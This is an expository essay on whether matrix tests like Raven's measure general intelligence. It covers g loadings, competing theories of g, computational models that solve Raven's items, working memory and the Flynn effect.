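Suppose a large group of people takes a matrix test, a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. Matrix and vocabulary scores correlate at .56, matrix and arithmetic at .48, and vocabulary and arithmetic at .42. Spearman's model assumes that each score combines a person's level of *g* with factors specific to that test, including luck on the day. If *g* is all that the tests share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with *g*. Because each test measures *g* imperfectly, matrix and vocabulary scores correlate less with each other than either does with *g*.

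Call the loadings of the matrix, vocabulary and arithmetic tests *a*, *b* and *c*. Then:

- *a* × *b* = .56
- *a* × *c* = .48
- *b* × *c* = .42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels *b* and *c*, which leaves *a*² = .56 × .48 ÷ .42 = .64. So *a* is .8, *b* is .7 and *c* is .6. Squaring these loadings gives the share of variance that *g* accounts for, which is 64 percent in matrix scores, 49 percent in vocabulary and 36 percent in arithmetic. The average is about 50 percent. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the usual range for intelligence tests as 40 to 60 percent.

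With three correlations and three unknown loadings, the equations nearly always have a solution, so a solution is not evidence that a single factor exists. A fourth test provides a check. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product, the correlation within one pair times the correlation within the other. If one factor explains everything, the three products are equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. In Spearman's own data for French, English, mathematics and music, they are nearly equal, at .34, .34 and .36.

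Other data fail the check. A sample of Scottish adults took the Wechsler battery, a widely used IQ test. Two of its parts involve building things (arranging blocks to match a design and assembling a cut-up object), and two involve numbers (arithmetic and repeating strings of digits). For these four, the products are .27, .11 and .06. The two building tasks correlate at .58 and the two number tasks at .47, far higher than a single factor would predict. Psychologists therefore add group factors, which only some tests share. Spearman had reluctantly accepted them by 1927.

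A test's loading on *g* also depends on the other tests in the battery. If a matrix test and two other reasoning tests all correlate with each other at .7, the matrix test's loading is .84, and *g* accounts for 70 percent of its variance. If the same matrix test is instead grouped with two verbal tests that correlate at .7 with each other and at .5 with it, its loading falls to .60, and *g* accounts for only 36 percent. The loading falls because *g* is now more verbal, even though the matrix scores are the same. A battery with many reasoning tests therefore makes a matrix test look like a purer measure of *g*.

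### How pure is a matrix test?

Sinick's figure of .8 is high, but other tests match it. Loadings usually range from .10 to .90 and average about .60. In the Scottish sample, vocabulary had a loading of .83, and general information and finding similarities between words both had loadings of .80. A vocabulary test depends heavily on what people have read and heard, so a test can have a high loading without being free of learned knowledge. Sinick's two reasons for calling matrix tests pure are therefore separate.

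The psychologist Gilles Gignac challenged the claim of purity in a 2015 paper, *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence*. He argued that a pure measure would have to relate very strongly to *g*, share no other variance with a narrower group of tests, and have almost no reliable variance of its own. Earlier studies had given mixed answers, partly because they used small samples and different methods. Gignac used three large samples and a bifactor model, which divides each test's variance among *g*, a group factor unrelated to *g*, and the remainder. The division for Raven's was roughly as follows.

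| Source of differences in Raven's scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| *g* | 50 percent |
| Fluid reasoning, apart from *g* | 10 percent |
| Skill specific to Raven's | 25 percent |
| Measurement error | 15 percent |

On these figures, the correlation between Raven's and *g* is about .71. The specific skill accounts for half as much of the variance in Raven's scores as *g* does. Someone who has this skill will probably still show it a month later, but it doesn't help them on the other tests. Gignac concluded that Raven's is not a particularly remarkable measure of *g* and advised researchers not to rely on it alone to estimate *g*.

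Sinick's .8 and Gignac's .71 differ less than the titles suggest, and some of the gap could come from the choice of test battery. A loading of .8 still leaves 36 percent of the variance unexplained by *g*, so neither figure supports calling the test a pure measure of *g*.

Psychologists still prefer matrix items for measuring reasoning. Weber, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, describe reasoning as typically the largest contributor to *g*, and as "not an exhaustive but at least a valid proxy" for general intelligence. This is compatible with Gignac's result, because reasoning as a whole can be close to *g* even if any single test of it also measures a good deal else.

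Their own experiments show how much a matrix score can depend on how the test is marked. They gave 198 university students 18 matrix items in which the students had to build the missing figure instead of choosing it from a list. The students got an average of 6.9 items completely right, or 38 percent. Each item combined two to five rules, and the students got about 30 of the 48 rules right, or 63 percent. The two ways of scoring ranked people similarly, with a correlation of .94, but students with few complete solutions differed widely in how many rules they had solved. In a second sample of 169 people, counting single rules predicted school or college grades better than counting complete solutions, especially at lower levels of ability. Conventional scoring ignores partly solved items, which may be one reason a matrix score isn't a cleaner measure of reasoning.

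Sinick's main example also shows that a child can do very well on a matrix test without having the verbal skill of a typical college-bound student. In May 1985 the psychologist Julian Stanley gave the untimed advanced Raven's test to the future mathematician Terence Tao, then a child. Tao scored 32 out of 36, against an average of 21 for British university students. That month he also scored at the 31st percentile for college-bound students on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Tao had had less time than an eighteen-year-old to learn words, so the comparison reflects his skills at the time and isn't a fair measure of his talent. Sinick also reports Spearman's finding that mental abilities correlate less strongly among more gifted people. If so, a matrix score is a poorer guide to other abilities among very gifted people, the group Sinick's argument about mathematicians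 concerns.

### The list of broad abilities

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model is the most widely used list of human mental abilities. It combines Cattell and Horn's theory with the three-level scheme Carroll published in 1993 after reanalysing 461 sets of test data. Its two levels below *g* are broad and narrow abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) names eight broad abilities that researchers commonly use.

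| Broad ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Solving new problems without relying on learned information or habits |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Understanding and using what a person has learned from their culture, such as vocabulary |
| Working memory | Holding sights or sounds in mind and doing something with them |
| Learning efficiency | Learning and storing new information |
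| Retrieval fluency | Bringing stored information back to mind readily |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, analysing and thinking with images |
| Auditory processing | Telling sounds apart and making sense of them |
| Processing speed | Doing easy tasks quickly while staying focused |

Longer versions add quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, reaction speed, specialist knowledge, physical movement, and senses such as touch and smell. Weber and colleagues count 16 broad abilities, and *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts 17.

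Matrix items belong under fluid reasoning, which *Intelligence across humans and machines* divides into three narrow abilities: induction (finding an unstated rule), general sequential reasoning (working step by step from stated premises), and quantitative reasoning (reasoning with numbers). Matrix items mainly test induction. If every ability counts equally, a matrix test covers one-eighth of the commonly used broad abilities, one-seventeenth of the longer list, and about 1 percent of the more than 80 narrow abilities researchers have identified. Yet by Gignac's figures, it accounts for about half of the differences between people in *g*. This is possible because people who score high on one of the listed abilities tend to score high on the others.

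The coverage figures change when researchers revise the list. They used to count learning efficiency and retrieval fluency as one ability, called long-term retrieval. Splitting it in two reduced the coverage of a matrix test from one of seven abilities to one of eight. The list also has critics. Horn never accepted that *g* belonged at the top. Smithson and Gauthier (2026), in *Is domain-general object recognition ability a novel construct?*, review studies that failed to find the expected broad abilities in scores from test batteries designed around the model, though one large study across six batteries gave more favourable results. The list is best treated as a provisional catalogue of the ways people differ on existing tests. Researchers have nonetheless begun to use it to score AI systems.

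One worry about such lists is that the makers of IQ tests may have chosen tasks that correlate with each other. Clearer Thinking, a non-profit project that makes decision-making tools, checked this with 3,691 people and 62 tasks. Some tasks came from academic research or crowdsourcing, and others were new. They included riddles, games, reaction time, following instructions, memorising and mentally rotating objects. Nearly every task correlated positively with nearly every other, and a single score for each person accounted for about 45 percent of the variance across the tasks.

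The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much variance as possible. It doesn't separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so it gives a higher figure than Spearman's method, 66 percent instead of 50 for the three invented tests above. With 62 tasks the difference is only about one percentage point, so the 45 percent is a fair estimate of how much the tasks had in common.

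The study makes it hard to dismiss *g* as a product of the usual choice of tests. But every task had to be practical in a simple testing environment such as a web browser. Clearer Thinking points out that the study left out finding one's way in nature, complex movement such as dancing, and advanced creative work such as making art. It also left out anything that takes weeks, such as running a project or learning a trade. These 62 tasks can't show whether such abilities would fit the same pattern.

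We can combine the two figures to estimate how well a matrix score predicts performance on another mental task. If *g* accounts for 50 percent of the variance in matrix scores and 45 percent in a typical other task, and the two have nothing else in common, a matrix score accounts for about 22 percent of the variance in the other task (.50 × .45). Actual figures can be lower. *General object recognition is specific* (Richler, Wilmer and Gauthier, 2017) reports results from 10,000 people who took a short matrix test and a vocabulary test on a website. The correlation was .32, so matrix scores accounted for about 10 percent of the variance in vocabulary. Among the roughly 1,350 people who also reported SAT scores, matrix scores accounted for 16 percent of the variance in mathematics and 6 percent in verbal ability. The website's tests were brief and the SAT scores self-reported, which tends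 to lower correlations. Even so, a matrix score predicts the average of many abilities better than it predicts any one of them, which it does only modestly.

### Recognising objects

Matrix tests measure rule induction. People also use "pattern recognition" to mean perceptual recognition. To study whether people who are good at one are also good at the other, Isabel Gauthier, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, and her colleagues have tested how well people tell similar objects apart.

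A person may be good at recognising cars simply because they like cars, so Richler and colleagues tested people on three families of unfamiliar, computer-generated objects called greebles, ziggerins and sheinbugs. Participants studied six members of a family, then saw three objects at a time and picked out the one they had studied. Average scores were between 70 and 84 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. About 1,000 people each took tests on two of the families, along with a test of memory for faces. Of these, 279 had also taken the matrix and vocabulary tests, and 137 had reported SAT scores.

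| Scores compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two different families of new objects | .48 |
| New objects and matrix test | .30 |
| New objects and SAT | .19 |
| New objects and vocabulary | .08 |
| Faces and matrix test | .08 |

So people who were good with one family tended to be good with another, but a matrix score accounted for only 9 percent of the variance in recognising new objects. To test whether general intelligence explained why the object tests correlated with each other, the researchers calculated how strongly two object tests correlate among people with the same matrix score. For ziggerins and greebles the correlation fell only from .63 to .59, and for sheinbugs and greebles from .47 to .41. If general intelligence were the main reason for the correlations, they would have dropped towards zero.

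A reanalysis of data on 213 people and eight familiar categories, including birds, leaves, mushrooms and planes, gave similar results. On average, skill with one category correlated at .49 with skill across the other seven, and at .47 after the researchers controlled for three tests of fluid reasoning. The World Economic Forum described visual ability as independent of general intelligence in an article titled *Why visual skills aren't connected to your IQ*.

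Later work found a much closer connection between object recognition and reasoning. In two studies in Smithson and Gauthier's review, a combined object-recognition score correlated with Raven's at only .31 and .16. But Gauthier and her colleagues have also given people several tests of each ability, which let them estimate the relation between what the object tests had in common and what the reasoning tests had in common. One such study found correlations of .57 and .46 between fluid reasoning and recognition of two separate families of objects. The highest estimate, .71, comes from a 2024 study by Smithson, Chow and Gauthier, who measured *g* with matrices, number series and grammatical reasoning. Smithson and Gauthier think this estimate is probably the most accurate, because the study had better measures and a larger sample.

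Measurement error explains part of the difference. A test's reliability, from 0 to 1, is how consistently it ranks people. Low reliability weakens the correlation between two tests, because luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness* (Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier, 2026) reports a correlation of .63 between object recognition and *g* in 154 American adults, who took eight object-recognition tests and, for *g*, Raven's, number series and vocabulary. The two combined scores had reliabilities of .90 and .87, so the corrected correlation is .63 ÷ √(.90 × .87), or .71, the same as the estimate Smithson and Gauthier prefer.

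The variety of tests is the other part of the explanation. Each test has peculiarities unrelated to the ability it is named for. Adding up scores from several different tests dilutes these peculiarities, so the total better reflects what all the tests share. Smithson and Gauthier point out that this includes *g*, because *g* affects every test. A single test with greebles may therefore understate the connection between object recognition and intelligence.

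A correlation of .71 means that differences in *g* account for half of the variance in object recognition. Some of the other half matters in practice. Gronau and colleagues asked participants to remember where on a screen each of a long series of objects had appeared. Object-recognition ability explained 9 percentage points more of the variance in their accuracy than *g*, working memory, basic vision, age and gender did together. In other research that Smithson and Gauthier review, it predicted how well people found lung nodules in medical images, beyond what intelligence and experience predicted.

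The two main senses of "pattern recognition" therefore refer to different abilities in people, though the difference is smaller than the 2017 figures suggested. Fluid reasoning seems more closely related to *g* than object recognition is. The correlation of .71 between object recognition and *g*, which excludes measurement error and the peculiarities of single tests, means that they share about 50 percent of their variance. Excluding the same two things from Gignac's figures for Raven's leaves 60 percent of the variance, and *g* accounts for 50 of those 60 percentage points, or 83 percent. The gap is approximate because the figures come from different samples and methods.

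Sceptics say the standard lists of abilities have missed something, and object recognition is a small case where they were right. Smithson and Gauthier searched the CHC list and found visual memory, visualisation and perceptual speed, but no ability centred on telling apart similar members of one category. Earlier tests had mostly used one kind of object or one format, so nobody could see a general skill behind them. But *g*, estimated from the old kinds of test, already accounted for about half of the variance in the new one, so the missing ability was not wholly unrelated to what the older tests measured.

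Tests of basic perceptual recognition, such as telling a chair from a table, are so easy that nearly all healthy adults get almost every question right. Doctors use these tests to detect brain damage, but healthy adults' scores vary too little to contribute to *g*.

### Rival explanations of *g*

Researchers broadly agree that scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, but not on why. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare two kinds of measurement. Readings from several thermometers correlate because temperature causes all of them, and a factor extracted from the readings represents temperature. An economic index also summarises figures that tend to move together, but it doesn't cause them. *g* could be a cause of test scores, like temperature, or only a summary of them, like the index.

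On the thermometer view, *g* is a single property of a person, such as the speed or efficiency of their brain, that affects everything they do. This was Spearman's view, and it is still the most common. It is a simple explanation of the correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues object that after a century of research, researchers still don't agree on what the property is, how it develops or how it works in the brain.

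Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any such property. He supposed that the mind contains a huge number of small independent processes, which he called bonds, and that tests correlate because each one draws on a sample of bonds and these samples overlap.

Thomson's model can reproduce the three correlations that gave the loadings of .8, .7 and .6. Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, all equally important and varying independently from person to person. The matrix test draws on 6,400 of them at random, the vocabulary test on 4,900 and the arithmetic test on 3,600. Because the matrix test samples 64 percent of all bonds, it will on average use 64 percent of the vocabulary test's bonds, or 3,136. The correlation between the two tests is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the sample sizes, which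 is 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900), or .56. The same calculation gives .48 for matrices and arithmetic and .42 for vocabulary and arithmetic. A psychologist who saw only the scores would extract the same *g* with the same loadings, although none of these people has a general ability.

The matrix test shares 64 percent of its variance with *g* (the square of its loading), and in Thomson's model it also uses 64 percent of the bonds. But this counts only the bonds that the tests could have drawn on. If the mind contained another 90,000 bonds that none of the three tests ever used, the correlations would be the same, but the matrix test would cover 6.4 percent of the mind.

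The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, though they should draw on few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks, but scores on them often correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also cause very specific losses, which is odd if every ability is spread over thousands of shared bonds. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are robust.

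Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more structured version of sampling theory. It holds that tests draw on specific processes, such as those for handling words or shapes, and on general executive processes, which keep a goal in mind and control attention. Most tests need some of the executive processes, so these account for most of the overlap between tests. A matrix test would have a high loading on the general factor because it depends heavily on them.

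The fourth explanation is mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities help each other develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. They borrowed their equations from ecology, where biologists use them for species that benefit one another. In their model, each ability has its own limit, set by genes and environment, and grows until its level equals that limit plus the help it gets from the other abilities.

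Suppose three abilities each get help equal to a fifth of the level of each of the others. Solving the equations shows that an ability's final level depends four times as much on its own limit as on either of the other two. If the limits vary equally and are uncorrelated, the variance of each ability is proportional to 4² + 1² + 1², or 18. The variation that two abilities share is proportional to (4 × 1) + (1 × 4) + (1 × 1), or 9. The correlation between them is therefore 9 ÷ 18, or .50.

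All three abilities correlate at .50 with one another, though their limits are unrelated. Extracting a factor gives each a loading of .71, so *g* appears to account for half of the variance. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that, in general, a mutualism model with equal interactions predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Testing more people of the same age would therefore not help to choose between the models.

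These explanations give different reasons for a matrix test's high loading.

| Explanation | What a high loading means |
|---|---|
| One common cause | The test depends strongly on a single general property |
| Sampling | The test uses a large part of the pool of processes that tests draw on |
| Process overlap | The test relies on executive processes that many other tests also need |
| Mutualism | The ability it measures has given or received a lot of help during development |

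A high loading means that a test comes close to a single core of intelligence only if the first explanation is right. If mutualism is right, there is no core, and matrix reasoning is one of several abilities that developed together. If sampling is right, a high loading shows that a test is broad, and a mixture of undemanding tasks could load as highly as a clever puzzle. Sinick's .8 and Gignac's .71 are equally consistent with all four explanations, so neither can support the claim that intelligence consists mostly of solving matrices.

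Choosing between the explanations requires other kinds of data, such as measurements of the same people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and people who started with better matrix reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor or one based on investment theory, in which people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge but knowledge does not improve reasoning.

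This is evidence that abilities help each other, but it covers only two abilities over a short period at the end of adolescence, and the comparison didn't include sampling or process overlap. Gignac has argued against mutualism, saying that *g* is already stable from about the age of three, whereas mutualism should produce weaker correlations in young children. Van der Maas and Kan replied that the theory doesn't imply this. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a common cause, sampling and mutualism may all contribute to *g*.

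## How people solve matrix tests

A matrix score could reflect one simple ability, such as spotting a regularity, or several abilities working together. Correlations between scores can't show which, because people may reach the same score in different ways. Carpenter, Just and Shell studied how people solve Raven's items in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990). They recorded students working on the items, then wrote two computer programs that solved them in a similar way.

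### Five kinds of rule

John Raven, a student of Spearman, devised the test in the 1930s for a family study of intellectual disability. According to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023), he had to test parents and children in homes, schools and noisy workplaces, and some of them couldn't read. He therefore needed items that were short, wordless and almost self-explanatory. The easiest ones show a single picture with a piece missing, and a solver can fill the gap by continuing the lines, which Yang and Kunda class as perceptual processing. The harder items also require inductive reasoning about abstract symbols.

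Carpenter and colleagues studied the Advanced version, which psychologists use with able adults. They found that five kinds of rule, alone or combined, account for nearly all of its items.

| Rule | What happens along a row |
|---|---|
| Constant | A feature stays the same, though it may differ in the next row |
| Progression | A feature changes by steps, such as one, two and three black squares |
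| Addition or subtraction | The first two figures combine to make the third, or one is taken away from the other |
| Three values | Three values of a feature appear once each, such as a diamond, a triangle and a square |
| Two values | A mark appears in two of the three figures and is missing from the other |

The item with the ring, cross and dot described earlier follows the two-values rule once for each mark. This rule was the most abstract of the five, because a solver has to treat the absence of a mark as part of the pattern.

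In the main experiment, 12 students at Carnegie Mellon University solved 34 items while thinking aloud, and a camera tracked their eyes. They made 10.5 errors on average, ranging from 2 to 20. Another 22 students solved 40 similar items in silence and then explained the rules they had used. Across the two groups, students got about 16 percent of items with one rule wrong, and 59 percent of items with three or four rules. The number of rules in an item, not counting constants, accounted for 57 percent of the variance in how hard the first group found the items.

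Some items were also hard because it was unclear which figures belonged together. In one, each row contains rectangles, curves and straight lines. The solver has to group these by whether they are horizontal or vertical, but the natural first step is to look for a separate rule for each shape. On items with misleading cues like this, students' spoken reports showed that in 74 percent of errors they had grouped the figures wrongly or couldn't tell how to group them.

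The eye movements show how much work an item takes. The eye-movement figures come from items that used only the three-values rule, one to three times each.

| Average number per item | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans along a whole row or column | 7.2 | 11 | 25 |
| Runs of looking back and forth between two figures | 2.3 | 6 | 16.2 |

Students made more back-and-forth comparisons on harder items, but each comparison took about the same number of glances regardless of how many rules the item had. They also reported the rules one at a time. On items with two rules, they stated the first after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later. On items with three rules, the gaps were about 24 seconds.

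The best and the worst students all worked in this step-by-step way, and nobody solved the items without it. It therefore contributes a lot to performance but explains none of the differences between their scores.

### Two programs that take the test

The first program, FAIRAVEN, consists of 121 small instructions, each of which runs when certain information is in the program's memory. It compares neighbouring figures, looks for a rule that fits the differences, checks the rule against the second row and applies it to the third. It can't process images, so the researchers supplied a written description of each figure, based on how a separate group of people had described it. They argued that students had no trouble seeing squares and lines, so vision could not explain why some did better than others.

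FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the median student. It had no two-values rule. It also pursued every possible rule at once, so it had too much to keep track of on complicated items, and it couldn't try again when it had grouped the figures wrongly.

The second program, BETTERAVEN, has the missing rule and a better way of matching figures, including matching a figure with nothing. It also has a goal monitor, a set of 15 instructions that breaks the problem into subgoals and records which ones the program has reached. The monitor makes the program look for one rule at a time and backtrack when a guess fails. BETTERAVEN solved 32 items, as many as the best student. The researchers then disabled parts of it to see how much each mattered.

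| Solver | Items solved out of 34 |
|---|---|
| FAIRAVEN | 23 |
| BETTERAVEN | 32 |
| BETTERAVEN without the two-values rule | 23 |
| BETTERAVEN, able to hold five rules before losing track of its goals | 28 |
| The same, able to hold four rules | 24 |
| The same, able to hold three rules | 21 |

Removing the two-values rule lowers the score of the program BETTERAVEN by 28 percent, and limiting its memory to three rules lowers it by 34 percent. These losses measure how much the rule and the memory contribute to the program's score, not a person's. They can't simply be added, because the two-values rule mostly occurs in items that also have many rules to keep track of.

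Carpenter and colleagues concluded that Raven's measures the ability to break a problem into parts and work through them, which everyone shares, and the abilities to manage goals and form abstractions, which vary between people. Their programs support this fairly well. On 52 of 59 features, BETTERAVEN used the same rule that most of the better students reported. The match is looser for FAIRAVEN, which got none of the easier items and 90 percent of the harder ones wrong, whereas students with scores near the median got 17 percent and 70 percent wrong. Both programs also started with a list of possible rules, so they only had to recognise which ones applied. Carpenter and colleagues had also designed them with the students' behaviour in mind. The programs show that this combination of parts is enough to do well on the test, but people may not use the same parts.

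A second experiment tested the claim about goals more directly. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers taught 45 students a method that left them little to discover but required them to remember a chain of unfinished subgoals. Errors on the puzzle correlated at .77 with errors on Raven's, and at .57 among the 34 students with higher Raven's scores. At least in this small group, a task with almost no rule induction predicted matrix scores better than most reasoning tests do. The researchers noted that the two tasks may also share some abstraction, because the player has to recognise many different arrangements of discs as cases for the same method.

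Later programs with very different designs still separate finding rules from managing the search for them. Rasmussen (2010), in *A neural modelling approach to investigating general intelligence*, built a model from simulated nerve cells. Three modules each look for a different type of rule, and a controller chooses among them. The model's accuracy depended on the size of the network and on settings in the controller, such as how good a rule had to be before the model accepted it.

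### Working memory and the clock

If solving matrices depends on keeping goals and partial results in mind, people with better working memory should score higher. They do, but researchers disagree about how strong the relationship is. *Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) combined 86 samples and estimated a correlation of .48 between working memory and general intelligence after correcting for measurement error, or about 23 percent shared variance. Other researchers used several tests of each ability to isolate what the tests had in common, and estimated that working memory and fluid reasoning share about 50 percent of their variance. On either estimate, working memory is substantially related to reasoning but is not the same ability.

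The largest set of figures for Raven's Advanced test alone comes from *Process differences as a function of test modifications* (Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022), which combined 142 studies of 26,848 people and sorted the studies by how much time people had per item. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error in Raven's but not in the other tests.

| Correlation of Raven's Advanced with | Slow or untimed | Standard time | Faster |
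|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial visualisation, such as imagining folded paper | .44 | .57 | .70 |
| Other tests of fluid reasoning | .55 | .53 | .50 |
| Working memory | .31 | .34 | .36 |
| Quick clerical tasks that load memory, such as swapping digits for symbols | .17 | .31 | .52 |

Under standard timing, working memory accounts for about 11 percent of the variance in matrix scores and spatial visualisation for about 32 percent. The second figure counts against the view of Carpenter and colleagues that the visual side of the test matters little to differences between people. Spatial tests may also require people to keep track of several steps, which would explain some of the overlap. The programs worked from written descriptions, so they could not be used to test whether the visual side matters.

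The table also shows that the test draws on a different mixture of abilities when the time limit changes. Some of the figures are uncertain. The .70 for spatial visualisation could plausibly be anything from .31 to .89, and the .17 comes from only two studies. Still, the rise from .17 to .52 is large, and Tatel and colleagues conclude that people in a hurry may use different strategies. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* reports a similar conclusion by the psychologist Adam Chuderski, who found that studies with more time pressure produced a stronger link between working memory and Raven's. He followed this up by giving several tests of each ability to 1,377 people aged 15 to 46. In the figures from Tatel and colleagues, however, the link between working memory and Raven's grows only from .31 to .36.

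The theory also predicts that working memory matters most on the items with the most rules. The first researchers to test this, in 2005, found that the correlation between scores on a memory test and success on an item did not grow with the number of rules. They concluded that the number of goals a person can hold in memory doesn't explain why memory and reasoning are correlated, and suggested control of attention as a possible link. Others replied that a single memory test is too noisy to reveal the effect, and when they combined several tests, the correlation did grow as items got harder. This supports the idea that harder items demand more of working memory, but test scores alone don't show whether a person who loses track of a goal has run out of memory capacity or let their attention wander.

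### Solving grid puzzles

Raven's items offer eight possible answers, so a wrong choice reveals little about how a person went wrong. The puzzles in Chollet's ARC series instead show a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and draw the result for a new grid. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) selected 75 of these puzzles for a version called CogARC and recorded every click as people solved them. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

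In the first experiment, 40 people solved the puzzles under supervision over a video call and got 89.5 percent right. In the second, 220 people did them online and got 80.1 percent right, with individual scores from 13.7 to 100 percent. Depending on the puzzle, between 12 and 98 percent of the online group solved it on the first attempt. Difficulty rose with the number of concepts in the rule, much as Raven's items get harder with more rules, and also depended on how the concepts interacted. It correlated at .61 with the researchers' ratings. The size of the grid and the number of colours made no detectable difference. People spent longer studying the examples of harder puzzles before they started drawing, but the number of unnecessary clicks was unrelated to difficulty, so most of the challenge was in finding the rule.

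People often gave the same wrong answers. One puzzle asked them to complete a rotating pattern. On the first attempt, 54 people got it right, while 71 gave one of the same three wrong answers. In another puzzle, the rule was to turn any connected group of fewer than three matching tiles green, and two mistakes kept recurring. People who made these mistakes usually reached their answer as directly as people who got it right. A few cleared the grid, started again and arrived at the same wrong answer.

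Ahn and colleagues attribute this to shared assumptions about which rules are likely, which let people learn from a few examples but sometimes mislead them. That fits people testing plausible rules, as BETTERAVEN does, better than random guessing. It would also fit a solver who sees a familiar type of change at once and never considers another. CogARC didn't test working memory, so it doesn't show how much a person's memory limits the search.

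### Scores that rise on their own

If a score can go up while related abilities stay the same, some of what the test measures is specific to the test. For example, giving BETTERAVEN the two-values rule raises its score from 23 to 32, although the rule fits in one sentence and would be of little use outside puzzles of this kind. Carpenter and colleagues think that knowing the rule also distinguishes some students from others. Scores on a test meant to need no learned knowledge can therefore depend on a small piece of it.

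Evidence on whether practice improves scores is mixed. Tatel and colleagues describe significant practice effects on Raven's Advanced, from both the warm-up set and the first items of the main set. But one team they cite found that people did no better on a short form of the test after 12 practice items than after two. CogARC participants got faster over a session of up to two hours, but their accuracy fell slightly. Each ARC puzzle has a new rule, so participants could carry over less from one puzzle to the next than in Raven's, where the same five rules recur. Tiredness could also have hidden some improvement.

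Teaching people how to approach the items has clearer effects. In one study that Carpenter and colleagues describe, sixth-grade pupils who learned a strategy like the one in the programs improved on the easier set of Advanced items. In another, researchers gave 425 US Navy recruits Raven's items in a training program designed to discourage shortcuts such as guessing by elimination. The correlation between Raven's and a broad battery of aptitude tests rose from .08 to .43 among low scorers and didn't change among high scorers. So teaching doesn't always make a score less meaningful. The low scorers' correlation was probably so weak before the training because many of them were not solving the items by reasoning.

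Training working memory is a more ambitious idea. If memory limits reasoning, enlarging it should improve every task that needs it. Ahn and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed and hard to replicate. In one trial they cite, Thomas Redick and colleagues gave young adults 20 sessions of practice on a demanding memory task. A second group practised a visual search task, to control for effort and expectation, and a third did no training. Both trained groups got better at what they had practised, but neither improved on the other tests, including those of fluid reasoning and working memory. This is evidence against the training, but it doesn't refute the link between memory and reasoning, because the training didn't improve working memory on other tests either.

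The largest rise in scores happened without any training program. Average results on intelligence tests went up in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it. Test publishers set the average IQ score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, at 15. Flynn estimated the following gains for American children between 1947 and 2002.

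| Test | Gain in IQ points | Where an average child of 2002 would rank among the children of 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's | about 27 | above 96 percent |
| Vocabulary | about 4 | above 61 percent |
| Arithmetic | about 2 | above 55 percent |

Children with high matrix scores tend to have larger vocabularies than others of their generation. But from one generation to the next, matrix scores rose sharply while vocabulary barely changed, so whatever raises one ability doesn't necessarily raise the other.

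Researchers disagree about whether the matrix gains are gains in intelligence. Flynn at first argued that they could not be. Measured against the children of 2002, the average child of 1947 would have a Raven's IQ of about 73, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and it is implausible that half of that generation was that impaired. Flynn concluded that the tests measure a kind of abstract problem solving only weakly linked to intelligence. He later saw the gains as more meaningful, suggesting that schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which is also useful outside tests.

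A comparison of archived answers supports part of the later explanation. People born around 1940 were worse than people born around 1990 at matching objects that look different but play the same role in a pattern, a skill FAIRAVEN lacked on the hardest items. A given raw score also doesn't mean the same thing in both generations. Of two people with equal scores, the one born earlier had typically worked out more of the rules. Some of the 27 points may therefore reflect a change in how people approach the test, so they shouldn't all be counted as a gain in intelligence. But learning to see past surface appearance is a real skill, so the gain isn't entirely an illusion.

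### What "pattern recognition" includes

The high *g* loading of Raven's reflects everything that solving the items involves, so it does not by itself show that intelligence is mostly pattern recognition. People have to guess how the figures correspond, test one rule while remembering another, notice when a guess has failed and go back. Gignac's finding that *g* accounts for half of the variance in Raven's does not show how much of that half comes from recognising regularities and how much from these other activities. The Tower of Hanoi result suggests that a good deal of it could come from keeping track of goals. AI programs that pair a pattern-matching network with a search procedure separate the two by design, but a matrix score combines pattern recognition and search.

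Diau could object that managing goals is itself a kind of pattern matching. In BETTERAVEN, for example, every instruction, including those in the goal monitor, takes effect when its conditions match the contents of memory. But if every step of thinking counts as matching, then the claim that intelligence is mostly pattern recognition describes how all mental abilities work, and a high score on Raven's supports it no more than a high score on any other test.

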